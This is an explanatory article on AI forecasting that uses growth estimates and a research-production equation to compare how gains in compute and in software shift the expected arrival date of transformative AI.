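# Software gains and compute gains: how speeding up each changes the date of transformative AI

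## What drives AI progress: compute and software

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. When it arrives depends on how fast AI systems improve. Developers improve them in two broad ways, by using more and better computing hardware and by learning to get more out of the hardware they have. In the short run, a developer can get a more capable system by either buying chips or improving the software. But the two may affect the date of transformative AI differently, because each may also change how fast AI improves afterwards.

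### Compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Most published measurements count the arithmetic operations in the largest training runs, in which a system learns from data. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, says that if the trend held until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today.

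Developers get more compute by spending more and by getting more for each dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5x a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar about 1.49x. Together these multiply to 5.2x, close to the growth in compute itself, so most of the increase comes from bigger budgets. Price-performance has also grown less steadily than spending. Epoch AI priced 24 types of chip sold from 2023 to 2025 and found an average gain of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), but until mid-2024 the gain was only about 6% a year. Price-performance then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips.

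The same growth in compute can be split by what happens inside a training run. In an analysis of large training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that developers used 1.69x as many chips each year and trained for 1.53x as long, on chips that were 1.41x as fast. (These multiply to 3.6x, a little below the 4.2x growth in that dataset, because some models lack some of the figures.)

Growth in compute depends on the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. A single developer can increase its training compute faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips or training for longer, but the industry as a whole cannot do so indefinitely.

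### Software and effective compute

Software progress is any improvement that gets more capability from the same compute. It includes better algorithms, data, training methods and agent designs. An agent is a language model with surrounding code that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats data as a separate driver, alongside compute and algorithms, but most measurements cannot separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, so it is simpler to group them.

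Researchers measure software efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's score with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Multiplying compute by software efficiency gives effective compute, a single measure of both inputs. Suppose a developer with 1,000 chips buys 1,000 more and finds a method that halves the compute needed for any given result. Its effective compute has quadrupled, so it can now train a system that would have taken 4,000 chips with the old method.

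Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early version of this calculation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained published image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. They also estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Compute grew by a factor of 300,000 over those years, which leaves a factor of 25 for software.

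The measure of software efficiency fits some methods badly, such as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counting this as a thirtyfold gain in software efficiency leaves out the compute needed to train the larger model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does much less to produce new ones.

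### Why growth is added in logarithms

Since compute and software efficiency multiply, their growth rates only add up after taking logarithms. Write *C* for compute, *S* for software efficiency and *E* for effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *S*, so log *E* = log *C* + log *S*.

If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and software efficiency by a factor *s*, then software's share of the growth is log *s* / (log *c* + log *s*). An input that does not grow has a growth factor of 1, and log 1 = 0, so its share is 0. Using the factors themselves instead of their logarithms would give that input a positive share.

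*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses round numbers for annual growth: 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment in hardware and 3x from algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to 11.25x, which the paper rounds down to 10x. On a log scale, better hardware accounts for about 17% of the growth, investment for 38% and software for 45%. Hardware and investment together increase compute by 3.75x a year. This is below Epoch AI's 5x, but the paper's figure covers hardware spending over a decade, while Epoch AI's covers frontier training runs since 2020.

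### How fast software improves

Software progress is much harder to measure than compute growth, and mistakes about it can change a forecast substantially. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built one of the best-known models of AI timelines, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

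The usual figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English prose. They fitted a statistical model in which performance depends on the language model's size, the amount of training data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

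At this rate, software would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a millionfold. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by 22 billion, with compute accounting for 58% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues (2024) were cautious about this calculation because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Their estimate also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do afterwards, including the training that teaches recent models to reason step by step before answering.

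A later estimate uses a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is what extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k* they looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

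The range around that 6x runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x, which is far faster than compute's progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama 2 alone implies 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x. Ho and colleagues (2025) also tracked the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and the central estimate rose to 9x. Their equation assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the largest improvements save a far larger proportion at large scales than at small ones.

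Estimates are higher for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has already reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by 16x a year at the median level and by about 60x a year on a weighted average. The results for single levels are erratic, ranging from about 2x to about 30,000x. One commenter on the full post suspected that the high numbers came from two models trained with unusually inefficient software, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. A rerun without them lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection.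 The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Developers behind the leader can catch up quickly because they can distil the leader's model and already know that the goal is reachable. The speed of catch-up shows how quickly a capability spreads to developers with less compute. The date of transformative AI depends more on progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy.

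Other measurements use the cost of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to this estimate, better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score on hard science, mathematics and programming tests by about 3x a year, and cheaper hardware cut it by another 1.3x.

After reviewing most of this evidence, a researcher writing in Gradient Updates guessed that software improves about 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The researcher also acknowledged that the studies share weaknesses. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some may tune their models to the benchmarks. The table converts the frontier estimates into shares of growth, assuming compute grows 5x a year.

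| Estimate | What it measures | Software gain per year | Software's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a fixed level of text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) | 38% (27–53%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a fixed capability across many benchmarks | 6x (1x–50x) | 53% (0–71%) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | One researcher's guess, including post-training | 10x (2x–50x) | 59% (30–71%) |

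The central estimates of software's share of AI progress range from about two-fifths to three-fifths. The 2025 paper's capability scale gives a similar result. The frontier rose about 0.55 units a year on that scale, and software alone would have raised it about 0.3. An even split between compute and software is a reasonable but rough summary.

### A day of progress

Speeding up AI by one day means reaching today the capability that the world would otherwise have reached tomorrow. If compute grows 5x a year and software efficiency 6x, effective compute grows 30x a year, or about 0.9% a day, so raising it by an extra 0.9% gains a day. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has lately risen 14 points a year. A day's gain would therefore be about 0.04 points, far too small to notice.

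The extra 0.9% that puts a system one day ahead of schedule can come from compute or software. Software normally supplies about half of each day's growth, so gaining a day through software alone takes nearly two days' worth of ordinary software progress. Gaining it through compute alone takes slightly more than two days' worth of ordinary compute growth.

Suppose transformative AI needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and an early gain adds one day's worth of growth. If growth then continues at its old pace, the world reaches that amount exactly one day sooner. The date moves by more than a day if the gain speeds up later growth, and by less if it slows later growth. A large enough slowdown would cancel the gain entirely or delay the date.

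Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that a day gained through software brings transformative AI forward by less than a day gained through compute. He reasoned that slower progress later offsets part of a software gain, while a compute gain continues to speed up later progress.

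## The argument: software gains are partly paid back, compute gains build on themselves

Christiano first estimated this effect in an online comment in 2023. He thought it quite plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring transformative AI forward by only about half a year. AI progress also depends on investors raising their budgets, chip makers improving the hardware, newcomers training for the field and companies building products. Better AI speeds up all of these, but they take time, so a one-year jump in AI moves them forward by less than a year. He expected the effect to vary between kinds of research. A method that is fairly obvious and quick to adopt, such as getting a language model to reason in steps, would have turned up soon anyway, so finding it early gains little.

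Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, made a more specific guess that July. He was arguing that ARC Evals, a group that tested AI systems for dangerous capabilities, should publish more of what it learned about language-model agents. The obvious objection was that developers would use the information to build better agents sooner. Part of his answer was that slower progress later would offset some of the speedup. If better agents sped up AI by one day, he guessed that the later slowdown would offset 0.5 days of it, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. Transformative AI would then arrive a full day earlier at 0, and about two and a half hours earlier at 0.9. He called this offset clawback. It is negative if later progress speeds up as well.

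He based his argument on what companies were spending. In 2023 they were spending billions of dollars on scaling up language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, then there was an overhang, meaning capability that developers could gain quickly because they had neglected one of the inputs. Investment in agents would rise as they became more useful, and the new researchers would soon find the easy improvements. Finding those improvements earlier would leave only harder ones for later. Some of the clawback would also come from smaller later gains in the work companies do to turn AI into products for particular industries.

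In a footnote, he extended the idea from agents to everything else, writing, "The average across all forms of progress is 0". Heavily funded areas tend to lie below zero and lightly funded ones above it, because lightly funded areas can expand more easily later. He thought all software progress was probably above zero, while "improvements in the quantity and quality of compute are well below 0". A day gained through compute would then bring transformative AI forward by more than a day.

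These are guesses. Christiano introduced the half-day with "If I had to guess", showed no calculation, and gave no figure for compute. He knew that others believed the opposite, that an early acceleration builds momentum and leads to further acceleration. He thought that theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI both supported his view, but he did not lay out the evidence. The claim about the average is better supported, because it follows from a short argument.

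### Why the clawbacks average zero

Suppose that every input to AI progress, including chips, algorithms, researchers' skills and investors' budgets, moves one day ahead of schedule. The world today is then as it would have been tomorrow, so transformative AI arrives exactly one day sooner and the total clawback is zero.

The next step is to divide that day among the inputs. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of current progress that comes from input *i*, measured on a log scale so that the shares add up to 1. Let *k*ᵢ be the clawback on a whole day of progress gained through input *i* alone, so that such a day moves the date by 1 − *k*ᵢ days. Moving input *i* ahead by one day of its own ordinary growth supplies only the fraction *w*ᵢ of a day's total progress. It therefore moves the date by *w*ᵢ(1 − *k*ᵢ) days. For changes as small as a day, the effects of the different inputs simply add, and together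 they must make one day:

Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *k*ᵢ) = 1.

Since the shares add up to 1, this leaves

Σ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ = 0.

The clawbacks, weighted by each input's share of current progress, sum to zero, so if one input's clawback is positive, another's must be negative.

With only two inputs, the clawback on one determines the clawback on the other. Suppose software supplies 44% of progress and compute 56%, and half of a software gain is later lost. Software then contributes 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 to the sum, so compute has to contribute −0.22 to bring it to zero. The clawback on compute is therefore −0.22/0.56, or about −0.4, and a day gained through compute would move the date by 1.4 days. Christiano's 0.5 does not give this result directly, because it was a guess about agents, which are a small part of software.

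The sum does not show which inputs have positive clawback, since it would hold equally well if compute gains faded and software gains grew. It also depends on moving every input that matters for later progress, including those that add nothing to capability today. Some of these depend on calendar time. A chip factory under construction opens when the builders finish it, and a student two years from a doctorate is still two years away whatever happened in AI this week. If everything else moves ahead by a day and these do not, later progress has to wait for them, so the date moves by less than a day and the average clawback on the inputs that did move is above zero.

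Christiano's comment describes a case of this kind, in which AI itself jumps ahead by a year but budgets, hardware and training follow more slowly, so half of the year gained is later lost. His footnote is compatible with this because it describes a different case, in which everything jumps ahead at once and none of the gain is lost.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a list of open questions from a research group that studies the future of AI, describes two ways progress could go when a leading developer stops scaling up for a while and then resumes. In one, progress has an underlying curve set by the calendar, and the developer catches up with it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and the delay is permanent. Applied to gains, the first picture has the world soon falling back to the curve, so the clawback is a full day, while in the second progress continues from wherever it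 stands and the clawback is zero. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

### How research turns into software progress

To get separate numbers for software and compute, one needs an account of where software progress comes from. Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

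d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

Here *A* is software efficiency, written *S* earlier. *E* now stands for experimental compute (the compute researchers use to try out ideas), not effective compute. The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when it gets more compute. Doubling the speed takes twice the compute if λ is 1, and four times the compute if λ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes values below 1 to researchers duplicating each other's work more often when more research goes on in parallel.

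The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β were 0, the same compute would produce the same percentage improvement however good the software already was. When β is above 0, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first and can find each only once. They have already used up two of these, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

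Compute is the only research input in this version of the equation. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this is plausible if compute limits research more than staff does, and they also chose it for simplicity. They were forecasting how slower compute growth would affect AI progress.

Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of software, *h*:

*h* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β.

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate *g*. This growth raises the top of the fraction at rate λ*g*, while software's own growth raises the bottom at rate β*h*. As long as the top grows faster, software progress speeds up, and as long as the bottom grows faster, it slows down. It settles where the two are equal:

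β*h* = λ*g*, so *h* = (λ/β)*g*.

In the long run, then, compute growth limits how fast software can improve. Better software cannot raise its own long-run growth rate, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reason the same way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the steady state is a reasonable benchmark because measured software progress has been fairly smooth, though they would not expect it to last if AI systems began to accelerate the research themselves.

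### A day of each, worked through

The following calculation uses the equation to trace what happens to a day gained through software and a day gained through compute. It is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that compute grows 4x a year, software efficiency grows 3x a year, and λ is 0.5.

The growth rates are rounded but realistic. The 4x for compute lies between Epoch AI's 5x for frontier training runs and the 3.3x that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total stock of chips. The 3x for software is close to the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for pre-training. The value of λ is an assumption. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same compute growth rate (4x) and λ (0.5) in a scenario about regulating AI developers, but did not estimate them either.

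In natural logarithms, compute grows at *g* = ln 4 = 1.39 a year and software at *h* = ln 3 = 1.10 a year. If software progress has reached a steady state, *h*/*g* equals λ/β, so λ/β = 0.79 and β = 0.63. Software's share of progress is 1.10/2.49 = 0.44 and compute's is 0.56.

#### The software gain

Suppose a researcher finds an improvement that puts AI one day ahead. Let *x* be the amount by which log *A* exceeds what it would have been. Because *A* is higher, the next improvements are harder to find, and software's growth rate falls by the fraction β*x*. Software therefore loses ground, compared with its old path, at the rate

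d*x*/d*t* = −β*h* · *x* = −λ*g* · *x*.

The second equality uses the steady state, where β*h* = λ*g*. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so after *t* years the day is worth

e^(−λ*gt*) days.

With λ = 0.5 and *g* = 1.39, λ*g* is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the gain halves every year. It falls to 0.50 days after one year and 0.13 days after three.

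The halving is easier to understand by counting research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* integrates the equation to show that *A*^β rises in step with all the research ever done, after subtracting duplicated work. In the example, compute quadruples each year, so the speed of research doubles each year, and so does the total. An early discovery is like a fixed amount of research already done. A year later the total is twice as large, so that fixed amount counts for half as much.

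Growing compute makes it cheap to do later what a developer skipped earlier. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends half of its compute on capability research could put that research off for a year and then follow the same path, a year late, with only an eighth of its compute. (The scenario differs in another respect, since research there gets faster as AI improves.)

#### The compute gain

Now suppose that the day comes from compute. Both training compute and experimental compute rise by a fraction *y* and stay that much above their old path for good. At first only the extra training compute counts, and it is worth one day. But the extra experimental compute also speeds up software research, by the fraction λ*y*. Software starts to move ahead of its old path, and as it does so the next improvements become harder, which slows it by β*x*:

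d*x*/d*t* = *h*(λ*y* − β*x*).

Software goes on gaining until the two terms cancel, at *x* = (λ/β)*y*. It closes the distance at the same rate, λ*g*, at which the software gain fades. Adding the software it has gained to the original day gives a total of

1 + (λ/β)(1 − e^(−λ*gt*)) days.

This is 1 + 0.79 × 0.50 = 1.40 days after one year and 1 + 0.79 × 0.875 = 1.69 days after three years. It levels off at 1.79 days.

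| Years from the gain to transformative AI | A day gained through software moves the date by | A day gained through compute moves the date by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 days | 1.00 days |
| 1 | 0.50 days | 1.40 days |
| 2 | 0.25 days | 1.59 days |
| 3 | 0.13 days | 1.69 days |
| 5 | 0.03 days | 1.77 days |
| Long run | 0 days | 1.79 days |

Compute supplies 56% of progress, so gaining a full day through compute alone takes 1/0.56, or 1.79, days' worth of ordinary compute growth. This puts compute 1.79 days ahead of schedule, and it stays there. Software starts on its old schedule, but in this example compute determines how fast software advances, so software gradually moves 1.79 days ahead too. Overall progress is then 1.79 days early. A software gain leaves compute on its old schedule, so software gradually drifts back toward that schedule.

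Software gains and compute gains both bring transformative AI nearer, however far away it is. If it is three years away, a day gained through software brings it forward by three hours, and a day gained through compute brings it forward by about a day and seventeen hours. This difference is larger when transformative AI is further away. If it is only a month or two away, the two gains have nearly the same effect.

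These values should also satisfy the rule that the weighted average is one day. After one year, software contributes 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22 and compute contributes 0.56 × 1.40 = 0.78, for a total of 1. After three years, the contributions are 0.06 and 0.94. The total is the same at every date because λ/β equals software's share divided by compute's share, so the fall in software's contribution always equals the rise in compute's.

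The software clawback after one year is 0.5, the same as Christiano's guess for agents. This match is not evidence for his guess, because he did not say how far away he thought transformative AI was, and in the example his whole range of 0 to 0.9 corresponds to transformative AI being between zero and 3.3 years away.

### What the numbers depend on

How quickly a software gain shrinks depends on λ and on how fast compute grows. If compute keeps growing 4x a year, the gain halves in six months when λ is 1 and in two years when λ is 0.25. After one year, a day gained through software is worth 0.25 days when λ is 1 and 0.71 days when λ is 0.25, while a day gained through compute is worth 1.59 and 1.23 days respectively. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life "on the order of months", which fits values of λ from about 0.5 upwards. If λ were 0.5 and compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the half-life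 would double from one year to two, because later research would take longer to overtake the software gain.

If the growth rates stay the same, the final size of the compute gain depends on how fast software improves compared with compute, and λ does not affect it. If software improved 10x a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, a day gained through compute would eventually grow to 2.66 days instead of 1.79. However, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, many measured software gains may come from larger training runs, in which case researchers have discovered less than those measurements imply. Part of what counts as software progress would then respond to extra compute at once, without years of experiments.

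#### Funding

The same decay rate makes Christiano's rule about funding more precise if each field of software research follows its own version of the equation, with λ = 0.5 and research effort growing at the field's own pace. If effort in a field grows tenfold a year, a day's gain in that field is worth 0.32 days after one year. If effort grows 50% a year, it is still worth 0.82 days. Spending on agents in 2023 looked set to grow very quickly, so it is plausible that much of any gain there would be lost later. But the loss depends on how fast funding grows in future, and low funding today is only a clue to that, so a neglected field keeps most of its gains if it stays neglected.

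#### Researchers as well as compute

Treating compute as the only research input makes the contrast between the two gains larger. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version in which research also needs people:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · (*E*^(1−α) · *L*^α)^λ,

where *L* is the number of researchers and α (alpha) is their weight in the research effort. They cite an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, where staff grew about 1.6x a year. Suppose these figures go into the example, with λ and the growth of compute and software unchanged. (β then has to be 0.35 to keep software growing at 3x.) Total research effort now grows only 2.2x a year, so a software gain takes about 21 months to halve. After one year the software day is worth 0.68 days and the compute day 1.15. After three years they are worth 0.31 and 1.32. The direction is the same, but the gap after one year falls from 0.90 days to 0.47.

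This version also quantifies the calendar problem. The weighted average of the two gains is now 0.94 days after one year and 0.88 after three, so the average clawback is 0.06 days and then 0.12. The average falls short of one day because the calculation leaves out an extra day's growth in research staff. That growth adds nothing to capability on the day itself, but it would have sped up software later. Including it brings the total back to exactly one day.

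#### Whether the extra compute lasts

The compute result holds only if the extra compute lasts. Christiano's post gives an example where it would not. If AI companies bought all the GPUs (the processors that run most AI) in 2023, he wrote, they would get an immediate boost from training bigger models the next year. The next boost would have to wait for TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, to make more GPUs, and the one after that would have to wait for new factories. Such a purchase mostly brings forward compute the companies would have had later anyway.

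Under the equation, if the extra compute vanished after one year, the gain would immediately fall from 1.40 days to 0.40, the part due to software discovered during that year. After two more years, it would be down to 0.10. The clawback over all three years would be about 0.9, slightly worse than for a software gain made on the same day. When Christiano put the clawback for compute well below zero, he can only have meant additions that raise the whole later path of compute, such as extra factories or better chips.

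The contrast between software and compute disappears if the two behave alike, as they do in the early part of *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post from November 2023. The post models capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each with a fixed pool of possible gains. Until AI can do most intellectual work, the world uses up the same fraction of each remaining pool every year. An early gain in one input leaves less in its pool and slows that input later. But overall progress slows at the same rate as the pools run down, so what remains of the gain is always worth exactly one day, whichever input it came from. Compute comes out ahead in the two-input example because it contributes to software research and its own growth does not slow after a gain.

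#### Whether ideas get harder to find

The sign of the software clawback depends on β. If β were 0, a software gain would never fade. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next one easier and the gain would grow with time, as people who believe in momentum expect. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, imply a β above 0, which means better technology does not raise the speed of discovery in proportion. Research on software and AI also points to a β above 0, as long as people do the work. If AI systems did research, better software would also speed up discovery by improving those systems, an effect the equation leaves out.

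## Whether software gains really slow later progress

Even if β is above 0, the effect of an early gain in AI software on later progress also depends on how soon someone else would have made the same improvement and how much extra money and talent the early success attracts.

### How later progress cancels a gain

Suppose a team finds a better training method this year that a second team would have found next year. For a year, AI is further ahead than it would have been. Next year the second team sees the method already in use and works on something else. The remaining improvements are usually harder to find, so the second team achieves less with the same effort, and the lead shrinks. The full lead would last only if the second team could find something just as valuable with that effort.

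This happens faster when the field's funding is growing and when ideas can be put into use quickly. For example, a new way of prompting a language model can be used the day somebody thinks of it.

Christiano's main example is chain of thought, which means getting a language model to reason in steps. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, people came up with it independently several times within two months of the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. It did not spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Christiano saw something similar in LangChain and AutoGPT, two early tools for building agents. Several groups had explored the same ideas independently, and the tools became popular before they worked in practice.

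In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture drew the opposite lesson from chain of thought. It noted that for a few years hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model. Once the technique became public, developers trained their models to use it and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture concluded that the delay had drastically slowed progress. If so, publicising the idea in 2020 would have seriously accelerated it.

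Christiano's account shows that discovery was easy, so no single discoverer mattered much, while Conjecture's shows that adoption was slow. How much an earlier push would have gained depends on why adoption was slow. If the models were not yet good enough to benefit, the push would have gained little until better ones arrived. If developers were overlooking something that already worked, it could have gained a year or more, though they would then have had less left to gain when they caught up.

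### How quickly other developers catch up

If software improvements are easy for others to rediscover, a developer that gets ahead through better software should not stay ahead for long. The most regular measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. By this measure, open-weight models were an average of three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. The 2026 lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

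Later figures vary with the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The general indexes may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

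Compute alone cannot explain how fast these developers catch up. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Software in the broad sense, which includes data and distillation, must have made up for most of the gap in compute.

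But much of this catching up may be copying. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, lag by three to six months, and the lag could grow to nine as American developers make distillation harder and the US government restricts rented chips. If so, some of the catching up has depended on learning from better models.

The lag therefore measures how long a developer can keep a software advantage to itself, but clawback depends on how much later the world would have made the discovery without that developer. Copying does not slow the leader down either, and it lets more people build on the improvement, which is one way an early gain might speed up later progress.

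### The case for momentum

People who believe in momentum expect an early success to bring in investors, attract talented people and give imitators something to aim at. Conjecture also argued that progress compounds, so even a small early rise can have large consequences later. It described progress as an S-curve that looks exponential until a research direction stops yielding gains.

Compounding by itself does not make clawback negative. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and all AI investment grows 20% a year, the extra money grows to about $12 billion after ten years but remains the same fraction of the total. More generally, if the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, then jumping to tomorrow's level today brings every later level forward by exactly one day, so the clawback is zero. This is true whether progress follows an exponential, an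 S-curve, or a curve that gets steeper without limit.

For the date to move by more than a day, the early success has to bring some other input forward by more than a day. Compute is the most important candidate. In the two-input example, suppose a day gained through software impresses investors enough to put the whole path of compute half a day ahead. The original software gain still fades, but software follows compute in the long run, so overall progress ends up half a day ahead and the long-run clawback is 0.5 instead of 1. If investors reacted strongly enough to put compute two days ahead, the clawback would be −1. The momentum objection therefore requires AI spending to respond strongly to AI progress and chip makers to be able to meet the demand, but it doesn't require β to be negative.

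Christiano expected the response to be smaller than that, since budgets, hardware and training take time. He added that spending money earlier makes it harder to increase spending later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* he imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more computers, though worse ones. Progress would then have been harder, because developers would already have done much of the budget growth that in reality came later. He also thought that the people most eager to scale up AI were already meeting diminishing returns as they waited for compute, funding and newly trained scientists, so getting more people excited would help less than proportionally. He did not think the question was completely straightforward, but he had not seen anyone lay out the case for momentum.

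In his other thought experiment, from the 2023 comment where he first estimated the effect, he supposed that GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, ten years early, and guessed that AI might then have reached its early-2023 level in 2018. Over those eight years, the lead would have shrunk from ten years to about five. That is much slower than in the worked example, where the lead halves every year, though getting GPT-3 ten years early would have needed far more spending as well as better software. The 2018 date is also a guess, so the thought experiment illustrates his view but doesn't test it.

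### A preliminary test from AI Impacts

A researcher at AI Impacts replied to that comment with some early, unpublished results. The researcher's best guess was that faster progress now does lead to slower progress later, as Christiano had said, but the group's data had not shown it.

The group compared two simple models, much like the two pictures in *Cruxes for overhang*. In the first, where the date sets the trend, how good AI looks at time *t* is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on

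*G*(*t*) = *G*₀e^(*at*),

where *G*₀ is the starting level and *a* is the growth rate. An unusually good result today is then mostly luck. It may change researchers' estimate of the trend, but it does not change the trend. In the other model, each day brings a small chance of an advance, the size of each advance is random, and every advance adds to the ones before it.

The researcher also described a model that the group had not tested but that was closer to the researcher's own view. In this model, advances come from a pool, and each can be discovered only once. Suppose each undiscovered advance has a fixed chance of discovery, so that half of those now in the pool would be found within a year. If somebody finds one early, there is a 50% chance that somebody else would have found it within a year anyway, and an 87.5% chance within three years. On average, the gain from finding it early halves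 every year, as in the worked example.

| Model | Effect of a large advance on later percentage growth | Clawback on a day gained |
|---|---|---|
| Trend set by the date | Slower growth until the trend catches up | 1 |
| Random advances | None | 0 |
| Pool of advances | Slower growth, because one advance has left the pool | Between 0 and 1 if new ideas keep overall progress steady; 0 if progress slows as the pool empties |

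An AI Impacts researcher looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and concluded that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. One sentence in the researcher's comment means the opposite, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion after it is clear. This fits the model of random advances, in which an early gain is neither offset nor amplified later.

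The researcher warned against relying on this because the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had analyzed it rigorously with statistics. Most of the trends were close to exponential, so a technology nearing the flatter part of an S-curve might behave differently. The group had picked its two models because many people seemed to assume them and the data made them fairly easy to check.

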